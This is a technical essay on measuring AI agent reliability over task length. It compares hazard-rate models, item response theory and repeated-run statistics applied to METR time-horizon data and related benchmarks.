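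An agent may also get several tries at a subtask within one run. If it succeeds on one try in ten and can tell when it has succeeded, twenty independent tries give it an 88% chance of completing the subtask. More tries can therefore make a hard subtask easy, as long as each try has some chance of success and the agent can reliably check the result. Without a reliable check, it may submit the first wrong answer that looks right.

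Ududec, in the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, gives a formula that covers all these cases. He splits a task into $n$ necessary steps and writes $\pi_i$ for the chance of doing step $i$ well enough, given that the agent has done the earlier ones well enough. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(\text{success}) = \pi_1\pi_2\cdots\pi_n = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln \pi_i\right)$$

Each term $-\ln\pi_i$ is the step's *surprisal*, which is close to zero for an easy step and large for a hard one. The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability $\pi_i$ already takes the earlier steps into account. A 50% success rate corresponds to a total surprisal of about 0.69. That total could come from 69 steps that each have a 1% risk of failure and contribute about 0.01, or from a single subtask with a 50% chance of success. The two accounts differ on whether the sum has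 many small terms or a few large ones.

Ududec fitted a model of this kind to METR's data, with separate effects for the AI model and the task and with length raised to a power. His fit accounted for different AI models doing unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. It left some correlations between tasks, with the same AI models getting surprising results on certain tasks, and he wasn't sure why. Groups of tasks that share a difficult requirement, such as specialised knowledge, would produce this pattern, because an AI model with that knowledge would do unexpectedly well on all of them. The pattern would also appear if a model made more small slips in some fields of work than in others.

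### Difficulty as a property of the whole task

Item response theory does without subtasks altogether. It gives each task a single difficulty $b$, and an agent of ability $a$ succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(a-b)}}$$

where $c$ is how sharply the task separates stronger agents from weaker ones. Kwa and colleagues, who credit human psychometric studies as their inspiration, set $b$ from human time. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, instead estimated $a$, $b$ and $c$ from which models succeeded at which tasks, using METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks.

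They then compared the estimated difficulties, which weren't based on human time, with how long METR's tasks take people. The logarithm of human time rose linearly with difficulty, with an $R^2$ of 0.81, so the line accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. Tasks that take people longer therefore tend to be harder for models.

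Both accounts predict that line, however. If many small errors cause failure, an agent has an even chance of completing a task whose length equals its half-life, so the estimated difficulty of a task rises with the logarithm of its length. If the hardest subtask causes failure and subtask difficulties have an exponential tail, the greatest difficulty also grows in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. A single difficulty value for a task can therefore represent either sixty small risks or one obstacle.

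Liu and colleagues also discarded information that would help distinguish these possibilities. They counted a METR task as a success if the model succeeded in at least half of its runs. A model that succeeded in four of eight runs therefore got the same score as one that succeeded in all eight.

### What the hard parts might be

Lawrence Chan, who co-authored METR's time-horizon paper and posts on the forum LessWrong as LawrenceC, appears to have written a list of five explanations for why models do worse on long tasks, based largely on experience at METR. Two of them don't require a hard subtask. The first is that more steps give an agent more chances to fail. The author considers this definitely part of the explanation, but he warns against treating human time as proportional to an agent's steps and notes that simple versions of the idea can't explain why time horizons differ between fields.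 The second is that a long run puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, because the run is far longer than the tasks it trained on, and it may also start to imitate its own earlier mistakes.

Any of the other three could be the hard part. Long tasks may require more *taste*. A ten-line function involves few decisions, and an automatic test can check whether it works. An eight-hour project involves design choices that are harder to score, and a month-long one may involve negotiating with whoever ordered the work, or writing code that other people can maintain. METR scores even its long tasks automatically, but taste may still affect how well an agent designs a complicated program or improves an experiment.

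Long tasks may also require narrower expertise. METR's rule against tasks that split into independent pieces may have contributed, since many of its long tasks are cryptography or machine-learning problems that require know-how that is hard to look up. The list's author doubts that this explains much of METR's results, because models seem to have strong expertise in those fields, but he thinks it could matter more for large tasks elsewhere. METR's David Rein, however, thought expertise was what made the hash-collision task hard. General expertise may not be enough for that task, since an agent well versed in textbook cryptography can still miss the one weakness in a modified algorithm.

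The third candidate is *managing time and resources*, which the author considers neglected. An agent can write a simple script in one go, but to get the best result from eight hours of machine-learning experiments, it has to divide its remaining time and computing power among several ideas and abandon the bad ones. Models are often poor at estimating how long their own work takes, and they tend to persist with failing approaches.

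This last candidate doesn't fit the formula $F(a)^n$ very well. The formula assumes that longer tasks draw more subtasks from the *same* pool, but dividing up eight hours is harder than dividing up five minutes because there is more to divide. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes the extra work that comes from combining goals, such as switching between them, checking one against another and keeping track of what is done. If such work makes a larger share of subtasks too hard as tasks grow, success falls faster than exponentially. Suppose 0.5% of subtasks are out of reach in a task with 50 of them, and 1% in a task with 100. Success then falls from 78% on the shorter task to 37% on the longer one, whereas it would fall only to 61% if the share stayed at 0.5%.

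Failures of planning and taste are also hard to locate in a run. A poor design decision in the first ten minutes may cause no visible trouble until the seventh hour, when the agent makes one failed repair after another. Someone who looked only at the seventh hour might count several small errors and miss the decision that caused them.

### Is "the hardest subtask" just a name for where the agent failed?

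Unless difficulty can be measured independently of failure, the hardest-subtask account only redescribes failures instead of explaining them. Anyone can find the place where a failed run went wrong, call it the hardest subtask, and claim that the agent failed because the subtask was beyond its ability. They could do this even if every step carried the same 1% risk. The formula doesn't solve this problem, because $F(a)$ is a single number estimated from the success rate, just like the per-step error rate.

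One partial answer is that difficulties estimated from failures can also predict how long people take. Item response theory has a version of this problem because its difficulty scale has no intrinsic meaning, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They used METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time, then predicted how long people would need for tasks in other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, 92.3% of their predictions were between half and twice the time taken by the first people to solve the challenge. The correlation was moderate, with an $R^2$ of 0.45, and they had to leave out the challenges that no model solved, because failures alone don't show how far beyond the models a task lies. These are also difficulties of whole tasks, so the result doesn't show that one part of each task is responsible.

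We can test the hard-subtask explanation by predicting failures that haven't happened yet. If a hard subtask stopped an agent in one run, it should stop the agent in the next, and should usually stop weaker agents too. If the task instead had 69 steps that each carried a 1% risk of failure, two failed runs would break at the same step only about 1.5% of the time. Putting ability and difficulty on a single scale also predicts that a stronger agent can do every subtask a weaker one can. If weaker agents often complete subtasks that stronger ones fail, then "ability" is really several abilities, and the explanation has to specify which one each subtask needs.

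The most direct way to measure how hard each subtask is would be to give it to the agent separately, starting from a correct version of everything that comes before it. Suppose the agent completes 68 subtasks nearly every time and one subtask half the time. The hard-subtask account then predicts a success rate of about 50% on the whole task before anyone has run it. If the agent instead completes each of the 69 subtasks about 99% of the time, small errors would produce the same 50% success rate. Sourbut's guess about experience suggests another independent measure, the number of similar examples in the training data, although he expects it to be hard to decide which examples are relevant.

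Testing the subtasks separately works best when the hard part is something like a piece of knowledge the agent lacks. It works less well for planning, because whoever divides the task into subtasks has already done some of the planning. An agent might pass every separate test and still fail the whole task because it would never have divided the work that way, and an experimenter could easily mistake this failure for an accumulation of small errors.

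## Can the curve of success against task length tell the two apart?

Both accounts can produce a constant hazard rate, so a perfect exponential decline in success wouldn't have favoured either. But METR's results don't quite follow an exponential. Agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant hazard rate predicts, as if the risk per minute fell as tasks got longer. If agents really became less likely to fail the further they got into a task, that would count against the simplest version of step-counting, in which every step is equally risky, but the curve could bend this way for other reasons.

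### Three curves for the same results

Analysts have mainly fitted three curves to METR's data. Written in terms of the 50% horizon $T_{50}$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S_{\text{exponential}}(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

$$S_{\text{Weibull}}(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

$$S_{\text{log-logistic}}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

The exponential is Ord's half-life curve, and the log-logistic is the S-shaped curve that METR fits. The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter $\kappa$ to the exponential, which lets the hazard rate change with length:

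$$\text{hazard}(t) = \frac{\kappa \ln 2}{T_{50}} \left(\frac{t}{T_{50}}\right)^{\kappa - 1}$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is exponential. When $\kappa$ is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard rate falls, and at $\kappa = 0.6$, for example, each doubling of length lowers it by 24%.

The hazard rate of the log-logistic curve is $(\beta/t)(1 - S(t))$, which falls throughout if $\beta$ is 1 or less. METR's 2025 results imply a $\beta$ of about 0.86, so METR's curve already had a falling hazard rate when Ord proposed a constant one. The curves give very different predictions for long tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should complete 0.1% of ten-hour tasks under the exponential curve, 6% under a Weibull curve with $\kappa = 0.6$, and 12% under a log-logistic curve with $\beta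 = 0.86$.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted the Weibull and log-logistic curves to METR's data. He compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and checked the results with a model that estimated all the AIs' parameters together. The shape parameter was about 0.37 for people and below 1 for every AI, with leading AIs between 0.6 and 0.9. Better AIs had much lower hazard rates overall, but their shape parameters didn't vary with model size.

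Hamilton took the low values to mean that agents get better as they proceed, and the lower value for people to mean that they correct their errors better than agents do. He had in mind Peto's paradox from cancer research. Whales have far more cells than people and live longer, yet they don't get cancer correspondingly more often, probably because they evolved better ways of suppressing errors. He cautioned that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for early models that failed almost every task, and that length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in METR's tasks.

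The Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's log-logistic curve. Each fitted better for seven AIs, and the log-logistic fitted slightly better in the joint model.

Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant hazard rate, which he did in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He was persuaded because $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every AI. A better fit alone wouldn't have been enough, since the Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well. He slightly preferred the Weibull curve to the log-logistic because he found it more plausible in advance, and thought the data didn't clearly favour either.

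Later tests haven't separated them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares about a dozen ways of drawing the curve. For each one, the analyst hid an AI's results on one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The Weibull curve, the standard log-logistic and a smooth curve with no fixed formula all had similar errors. A log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all AIs did best, which suggests the slopes METR estimates for individual AIs are largely noise.

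### The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon

A constant hazard rate makes a prediction that is easy to check. Every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, however capable the agent is. For the other two curves, the ratio depends on the shape or slope:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = (0.32)^{1/\kappa} \ \text{(Weibull)}, \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta} \ \text{(log-logistic)}$$

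The table gives the ratios for three of Anthropic's models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is calculated backward from METR's published adjustments.

| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant hazard rate | any | | 0.32 |
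| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

These 80% horizons aren't direct observations. METR reads them off the log-logistic curve, so the ratio is only another way of stating the slope $\beta$. That could make the test unfair to the exponential, but one can work out how unfair. If the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$, the log-odds of success fall with the logarithm of length at a rate of

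$$\frac{\lambda t}{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}$$

which is always more than 1. A log-logistic curve fitted to plenty of such data would therefore have a slope above 1 and a ratio above 0.25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at that limit, and the two later models are far below it.

Part of the shortfall may come from METR's method. In early 2026, METR found a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made every curve too shallow and generally lowered 80% horizons. The figures for the first two models in the table predate the correction. The log-logistic curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks, because it predicts almost certain success there and a few failures make the whole curve shallower. When METR's analyst changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. The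 ratio rose from 0.10 to about 0.23.

Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve, because a task that METR lists as one hour might take people 20 minutes or three hours. METR estimated what the curve would look like without these errors by adding more of them, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating backwards. This raised Opus 4.6's ratio to 0.17, though the adjustment is very uncertain. With the Weibull curve, the same adjustment raises the ratio from about 0.10 to 0.18, which is equivalent to raising $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 0.66. So part of the apparent fall in the hazard rate could come from errors in the task lengths.

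The curve with a shared slope is probably the best guide, since it predicted hidden results most accurately. It implies a ratio of about 0.19 for every AI, which is still well below 0.32 but leaves less reason to believe that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 decline differently from earlier models. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low $\kappa$ because its 50% horizon was so much longer than its 80% horizon. A Weibull curve with a ratio of 0.09 would need a $\kappa$ of about 0.48. Hamilton's fit instead gave Opus 4.5 a $\kappa$ similar to those of other AIs. This puzzled Ord, who thought noise might be responsible.

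### How far the curves diverge at 99% success

The curves differ most where METR has the least data. The next table compares them for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The Weibull and log-logistic curves also share an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, which requires a $\kappa$ of 0.70 for the Weibull and a $\beta$ of 0.86 for the log-logistic.

| Success rate | Exponential | Weibull | Log-logistic |
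|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 52 s | 9 s | 17 s |
| 90% | 9 min | 4 min | 5 min |
| 80% | 19 min | 12 min | 12 min |
| 50% | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| 10% | 3 h 19 min | 5 h 30 min | 12 h 49 min |

Even two curves that agree exactly at 50% and 80% differ by a factor of two at 99%, and by more on long tasks. Curves fitted separately to the data needn't agree at 80%, and Ord reports that the 99% horizon from the fitted Weibull curve is a twentieth of the log-logistic estimate. We therefore can't tell from METR's data how short tasks have to be for an agent to succeed 99% of the time.

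More runs of the existing tasks wouldn't fix this. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For failure rates around one in 10,000, Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart would require more than 10,000 tasks, preferably independent. He adds that reliability on very short tasks might not reveal much about reliability on long ones, because they differ in more than length.

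### A falling hazard rate without safer agents

METR's curve compares success on one set of short tasks with success on a different set of long ones, and the hazard rate is inferred from the difference. METR records whether a run succeeded, not how far the agent got before it went fatally wrong, so the curve doesn't directly show hazard rates declining "as a task goes on", as the title of Ord's 2026 post puts it. By contrast, a medical study that used survival analysis would usually follow the same patients from month to month.

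Differences between tasks can therefore bend the curve. Let half of an agent's tasks carry a constant risk of 4% per minute and the other half a constant 0.25%, whatever their length. Average success is then

$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.04t} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.0025t}$$

| Task length | Success on risky tasks | Success on safe tasks | Average success | Apparent risk per minute |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
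| 10 min | 67% | 98% | 82% | 1.8% |
| 60 min | 9% | 86% | 48% | 0.6% |
| 240 min | under 0.1% | 55% | 27% | 0.25% |

A constant hazard rate fitted to the 60-minute result would predict 88% success at 10 minutes and 5% at 240. The agent would do worse than this on short tasks and much better on long ones, which is the pattern in METR's data. A Weibull curve through the first and last averages has a $\kappa$ of 0.6, about the value that Ord gives for AI agents. Yet the agent never becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, and the curve has this shape because almost all of its successes on longer tasks are on the safe ones.

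Demographers know this effect well. In 1979 James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard showed that when people differ in frailty, a population's death rate rises more slowly with age than any individual's risk, because the frailest people die first. Ord made the same point about AI agents in his 2025 footnote on suites of mixed difficulty, but he didn't return to it in his 2026 post.

Average success can make risk appear to fall over time even when it *rises* within every task. Suppose each task has a Weibull curve with $\kappa = 1.2$, so that the hazard rate rises by about 15% with each doubling of length, and success falls to 37% at 25 minutes on half the tasks and at 400 minutes on the other half. Average success is then 85% at 10 minutes, 48% at 60 and 29% at 240. The last figure is again far higher than the 5% that a constant hazard rate would predict from the 60-minute figure.

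Whether this explains METR's results depends on how much its tasks differ. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a separate difficulty for each task and compares it with how long the task takes humans. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AIs as a typical task 4.7 times as long. If each task had its own constant hazard rate, and these rates varied by that much in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 80% horizon would be about 0.18 times the 50% horizon, close to the shared-slope curve's 0.19. So differences between tasks are large enough to explain the curve's whole departure from an exponential.

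The 4.7 is probably too high as a measure of real differences in difficulty. In the comments on that post, a statistician who works with METR noted that it includes errors from tasks whose lengths are only estimates. But those errors bend the curve the same way real differences in difficulty do, so they don't support the idea that agents become safer.

The same post distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon: the length at which the agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, and the length at which it completes 80% of tasks picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post estimates the first at 21 minutes and the second at under a minute. Researchers at METR, whose curve is closer to the second meaning, doubted that the gap was so large. Still, 21 minutes is about a third of Claude's 50% horizon, which is close to what a constant hazard rate would predict for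 tasks of equal difficulty. This is weak evidence because the analysis assumed a logistic curve for each task.

Task differences would also explain why $\kappa$ hardly changes between AIs. They all attempt the same suite, so its mix of easy and hard tasks bends all their curves by similar amounts. If agents instead became less likely to fail as a task went on because they noticed and repaired their errors, we might expect newer models, which are better at this, to have lower values of $\kappa$. Hamilton found no such trend. The lower value for people, 0.37, may partly reflect pooling people with different skills, as Ord suggested in 2025 for the human results.

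None of this shows that the hazard rate within a task is constant. An agent may well become less likely to fail at each step once it has understood the problem and set up a way to test its work. The curve would fall more slowly than an exponential in that case too, so its shape can't show whether the rate is constant.

### What the curve leaves open about the two accounts

The mixed-risk example describes small risks, but it could equally describe hard subtasks. In the riskier half of the tasks, the 4% risk per minute could be replaced by a subtask that the agent can never do, which turns up at random once every 25 minutes of human time on average. In the safer half, one would turn up every 400 minutes on average. Every success rate in the table would stay the same. A falling hazard rate would then mean that hard subtasks are common in some kinds of work and rare in others, as we would expect.

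A separate set of results shows that a good exponential fit is weak evidence about the cause of failure. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) analysed 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve with the help of a program. It measured each problem's length by the five fastest human solutions. For each AI, it sorted the problems into six groups by length and fitted an exponential to the groups' success rates. The median $R^2$ across 22 AI configurations was 0.92, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 0.994.

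Holmes and Schmitt justified the exponential with the idea that a long chain of reasoning has a roughly constant chance of going irrecoverably wrong at each step. But they acknowledge that Project Euler is a poor test of that idea, because a problem there typically depends on finding one mathematical simplification, and after that a solver has little work left to get wrong. The success rates followed an exponential anyway. The $R^2$ also overstates the evidence for the curve, since each fit used at most six points and left out any group in which the AI solved nothing.

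They also fitted METR's log-logistic curve. The three strongest AIs had 50% horizons between 2.6 and 4.3 hours and 80% horizons between 1 and 1.35 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was therefore around a third, rather than a fifth as on METR's tasks. GPT-5.1's ratio was about a half. Project Euler problems are more alike than METR's tasks, which range from picking out a file to training a model, so the higher ratios fit the view that variety among tasks flattens METR's curve. However, the samples are small, and the two studies measure human time differently.

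All three curves also assume that success declines smoothly with task length, but METR's data show a clear exception for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans with a flexible curve shared by 26 AIs. Difficulty rose with length over most of the range but was nearly flat in that interval. Their models predicted results on unseen task families better than the log-logistic did, mostly because they fit this flat stretch.

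A constant hazard rate fits that stretch badly. An agent that completes 80% of two-minute tasks should complete under 4% of thirty-minute ones, because the longer tasks contain fifteen times as much work in which to fail. If the tasks are about equally hard for AIs, then the risk of failure in this range doesn't grow with the time a human would need. The hardest-subtask account can explain this if the hardest part of a thirty-minute task in METR's suite is no harder than that of a two-minute one. It could also fit step-counting, if the two-minute tasks happen to carry more risk per minute. Kwa and colleagues noticed a drop in success at around one minute, where the suite switches from single questions to tasks that agents carry out on a computer, so the way METR assembled the suite affects the curve.

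Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks, if METR manages to build them, could bring new flat or steep stretches. They also write an agent's success rate at a given length as an average over tasks of different difficulty:

$$p(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \beta\theta)}}\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the agent's ability and $\theta$ is the difficulty of a task drawn at random from those of length $t$. Averaging removes the information that would distinguish the two accounts. If an agent's success rate at one hour is 48%, we can predict how often it will complete similar one-hour tasks, but not whether a second attempt at a failed task has a good chance of succeeding or none.

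## What do repeated attempts at the same task show?

Running each task several times can show whether a 50% success rate means even odds on every task or certain success on half of them, which METR's success curve can't show. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of many one-hour tasks and succeeds in half of all runs. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, all eight runs have the same outcome on only $2 \times 0.5^8$, or 0.8%, of tasks. If the agent always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, all eight runs have the same outcome on every task.

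Two measures summarise such results. The all-succeed rate, written pass^k, is the chance that all of $k$ runs of a task succeed. The any-succeed rate, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one does. If $p$ is the agent's chance of completing a particular task and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over tasks, then

$$\text{all-succeed rate} = \mathbb{E}[p^k], \qquad \text{any-succeed rate} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[(1-p)^k]$$

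The table gives both for eight runs, for three sets of tasks with an average success rate of 50%.

| Chance of success on each task | At least one of eight succeeds | All eight succeed | Runs agree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% on every task | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 89% | 11% | 22% |
| 100% on half, 0% on half | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, show that this pattern is general. When the chance of success varies between tasks, an agent completes more tasks on every attempt, and fewer tasks at least once, than its average success rate alone would suggest. They propose using this gap to detect hidden variation. The gap can be very large. According to Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the customer-service tasks in a benchmark called τ-bench on one attempt, and 25% on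 all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only 2% of them on all eight.

### How much retries help

If every task is a coin toss, each extra attempt halves the share of tasks still unsolved. If all tasks instead carry the same constant hazard rate, an agent with five attempts at each task needs a 13% chance per attempt to succeed at least once half the time. It has that chance on tasks about three times as long as its single-run time horizon, so the retries roughly triple the horizon. If the agent completes some tasks on every attempt and the rest on none, five attempts don't change the horizon.

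Real agents fall between these cases. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the agent has to resolve an issue in a software project, and automatic tests check the result. They used the ten runs to estimate the results of five. For example, if a task succeeded in three of the ten runs, five runs drawn at random from those ten would include at least one success 92% of the time. The table compares their results for two models with what we'd expect if every task had the same chance of success.

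| Model | One run | Any of five | Any of five, if tasks were alike | All five | All five, if tasks were alike |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

For both models, four extra attempts gave about a third of the improvement they would have given if all tasks were equally hard. Still, DeepSWE-preview succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 37% of tasks, and Devstral-2 did so for 27%, so each model could do many tasks that it didn't do reliably. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and scores varied even with the model's randomness setting at zero. So when five runs agree, it's usually because different attempts led to the same outcome.

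Retries also bring diminishing returns. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that on any single maths problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many problems falls much more slowly because some problems have a very low chance of success. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a general rule that if the share of tasks with a success chance below $p$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $p^\alpha$ as $p$ approaches zero, the share still unsolved after $k$ attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts when $\alpha$ is 1, which is the case when success chances are spread evenly, and eight times as many when $\alpha$ is a third. Tasks that the agent can never do remain unsolved however often it tries.

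Retrying a whole task, like retrying a subtask, helps only if there is a way to tell a success from a failure. An agent that makes five attempts and submits one at random is no more likely to succeed than an agent that tries once.

### Impossible tasks and unlikely ones

Extra runs are a slow way to find out whether a task is impossible for an agent or just unlikely to succeed. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions of the agent then made eight more attempts at each of the 83 tasks and completed seven of the tasks at least once. With a 10% chance of success per attempt on every task, they would have completed about 47, and with a 1% chance, about six. The result is therefore consistent with a 1% chance on every task, but also with a modest chance on a handful of tasks and none on the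 rest.

A task that an agent always fails may not contain a hard subtask either. If a task has 500 easy steps, each with a 1% risk of a fatal error, the agent completes it in 0.7% of runs and will fail all eight attempts 95% of the time. A faulty task will also fail in every run if its scoring program rejects correct answers. Agreement between runs therefore measures how much tasks differ in their chance of success. It doesn't show where in a task the agent fails, or even whether it fails in the same place each time.

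### How often METR's runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian counted how often all of an AI's runs of a METR task had the same outcome. They calculated that about 60% of the sets of runs would agree if the runs were independent and each AI's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human. This is far above the 0.8% expected for eight runs with a 50% chance of success each, because many of METR's tasks are much longer or shorter than a given AI's horizon. For example, an AI with a 99% chance of success on a short task will complete it in all eight runs 92% of the time.

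In fact, 83% of the sets agreed and only 17% were mixed, less than half of the 40% that independence predicts. Tasks that take humans the same time must therefore differ a good deal in how likely an AI is to complete them. Part of this difference is common to all AIs, as when a task is harder than its length suggests. But Nguyen and Fithian also allowed for correlation between an AI's runs of the same task after accounting for the task's difficulty and the AI's ability. Such correlation could arise if, say, one AI knows the obscure software library that a task requires and another equally capable AI doesn't.

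*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) suggests that the common part is large. It estimates that one standard deviation of difficulty is equivalent to a factor of 4.7 in task length. If an agent has a constant hazard rate and a half-life of one hour on typical tasks, its eight runs of a typical one-hour task all agree 0.8% of the time. If the task is one standard deviation harder, the agent succeeds in 4% of runs, and all eight agree 73% of the time. If it's one standard deviation easier, the agent succeeds in 86% of runs, and all eight agree 31% of the time. So small, independent errors can also produce a lot of agreement, provided they're much more common in some tasks than in others. The factor of 4.7 is probably an overestimate, though.

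Agents are less consistent on other benchmarks. A group at Princeton ran each task five times and found that every model it tested solved substantially more tasks at least once than it solved all five times. The group concluded that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. But it reworded the instructions for each run, as it explains in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, so some of the inconsistency may come from the wording.

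Nguyen and Fithian's paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Moss's analysis is a forum post. But the 83% figure is a count from public data and doesn't depend on their statistical models.

### The horizon for four successes in a row

A high rate of agreement shows that tasks differ, but not whether small errors or hard subtasks cause the failures. Comparing horizons gives a sharper test. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard rate $\lambda$. One run of a task that takes people $t$ minutes succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and four independent runs all succeed with probability

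$$\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^4 = e^{-\lambda \cdot 4t}$$

This is also the chance that a single run would succeed on a task four times as long with the same hazard rate. The two chances stay equal when averaged over tasks, however much the hazard rates vary, as long as the mix of rates is the same at every length. The horizon at which four runs all succeed should therefore be exactly a quarter of the single-run horizon. In the earlier mixture of risky and safe tasks, four runs of a 60-minute task all succeed 27% of the time, the same as one run of a 240-minute task.

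If an agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task, all four runs succeed whenever one does, so the four-run and single-run horizons are equal. If agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, the single-run horizon is more than four times the four-run horizon. With a Weibull shape of 0.6 within every task, for example, the four-run horizon would be about a tenth of the single-run horizon.

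Zhao reports that Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría made this comparison in *The reliability gap*, an unreviewed preprint from October 2026. On average across AIs, the single-run horizon was 2.33 times as long as the four-run horizon in METR's older data and 2.39 times as long in its newer data. Both figures lie between the two predictions. Merlet Echavarría treated the ratio as a measure of reliability and drew no conclusion about how risk changes during a task.

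A simple model shows what an intermediate ratio could mean. Suppose small errors add a hazard rate of $a$ per minute, and subtasks that the agent can never do turn up at random at a rate of $b$ per minute. Small errors get a fresh chance to ruin each of the four runs, but an impossible subtask is either in the task or not. The single-run success rate is $e^{-(a+b)t}$ and the four-run rate is $e^{-(4a+b)t}$, so the ratio of the horizons is

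$$\frac{T_{\text{one run}}}{T_{\text{four runs}}} = \frac{4a+b}{a+b}$$

The ratio is 4 if small errors cause every failure and 1 if impossible subtasks do. If these are the only two causes, ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 imply that small errors account for about 45% of the total risk. But borderline subtasks alone could produce the same ratios, if the agent failed each one about a third of the time and a task at the agent's 50% horizon contained two of them on average.

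Repeated attempts also distinguish the two agents described earlier, which have identical success curves. The agent that fails at 5% of its many dangerous spots completes 55% of one-hour tasks in a single run, but only 11% of them four times in a row. The agent that fails at every one of its few dangerous spots completes 55% in a single run and also completes 55% of them four times in a row.

In the model, an extra minute of human time adds as much risk in a long task as in a short one. If longer tasks carry more risk per minute, the ratio falls below 4 even without impossible subtasks. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within each task but twice as high in tasks twice as long. The total risk then grows with the square of the length, and the four-run horizon is half the single-run horizon, which gives a ratio of 2.

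### Zhao's estimate of how risk changes within a task

Zhao's preprint, from November 2026 and also unreviewed, turns this kind of comparison into a formal test. It starts with a proof that a success curve alone can't settle how the hazard rate changes within tasks. In Zhao's model, the agent completes a task with probability

$$p = \exp\left[-Z\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{\gamma}\right]$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $Z$ is the task's frailty, which is higher for riskier tasks. The shape $\gamma$ works like the Weibull curve's $\kappa$, but within each task, so a value above 1 means a rising hazard rate. METR observes only the average of $p$ over tasks with different frailties. Write $u$ for $(t/s)^\gamma$. For that average to match METR's log-logistic curve with slope $\beta$, the frailties must satisfy

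$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-uZ}\right] = \frac{1}{1 + c\,u^{\beta/\gamma}}$$

for some constant $c$. If $\gamma$ is at least as large as $\beta$, mathematicians already know a distribution of frailties that does this. If $\gamma$ is smaller than $\beta$, the right-hand side is flat at $u = 0$. The slope of the left-hand side there is minus the average frailty, so the average frailty would have to be zero, and no task would ever fail. The curve is therefore compatible with every $\gamma$ from $\beta$ upwards and with none below it.

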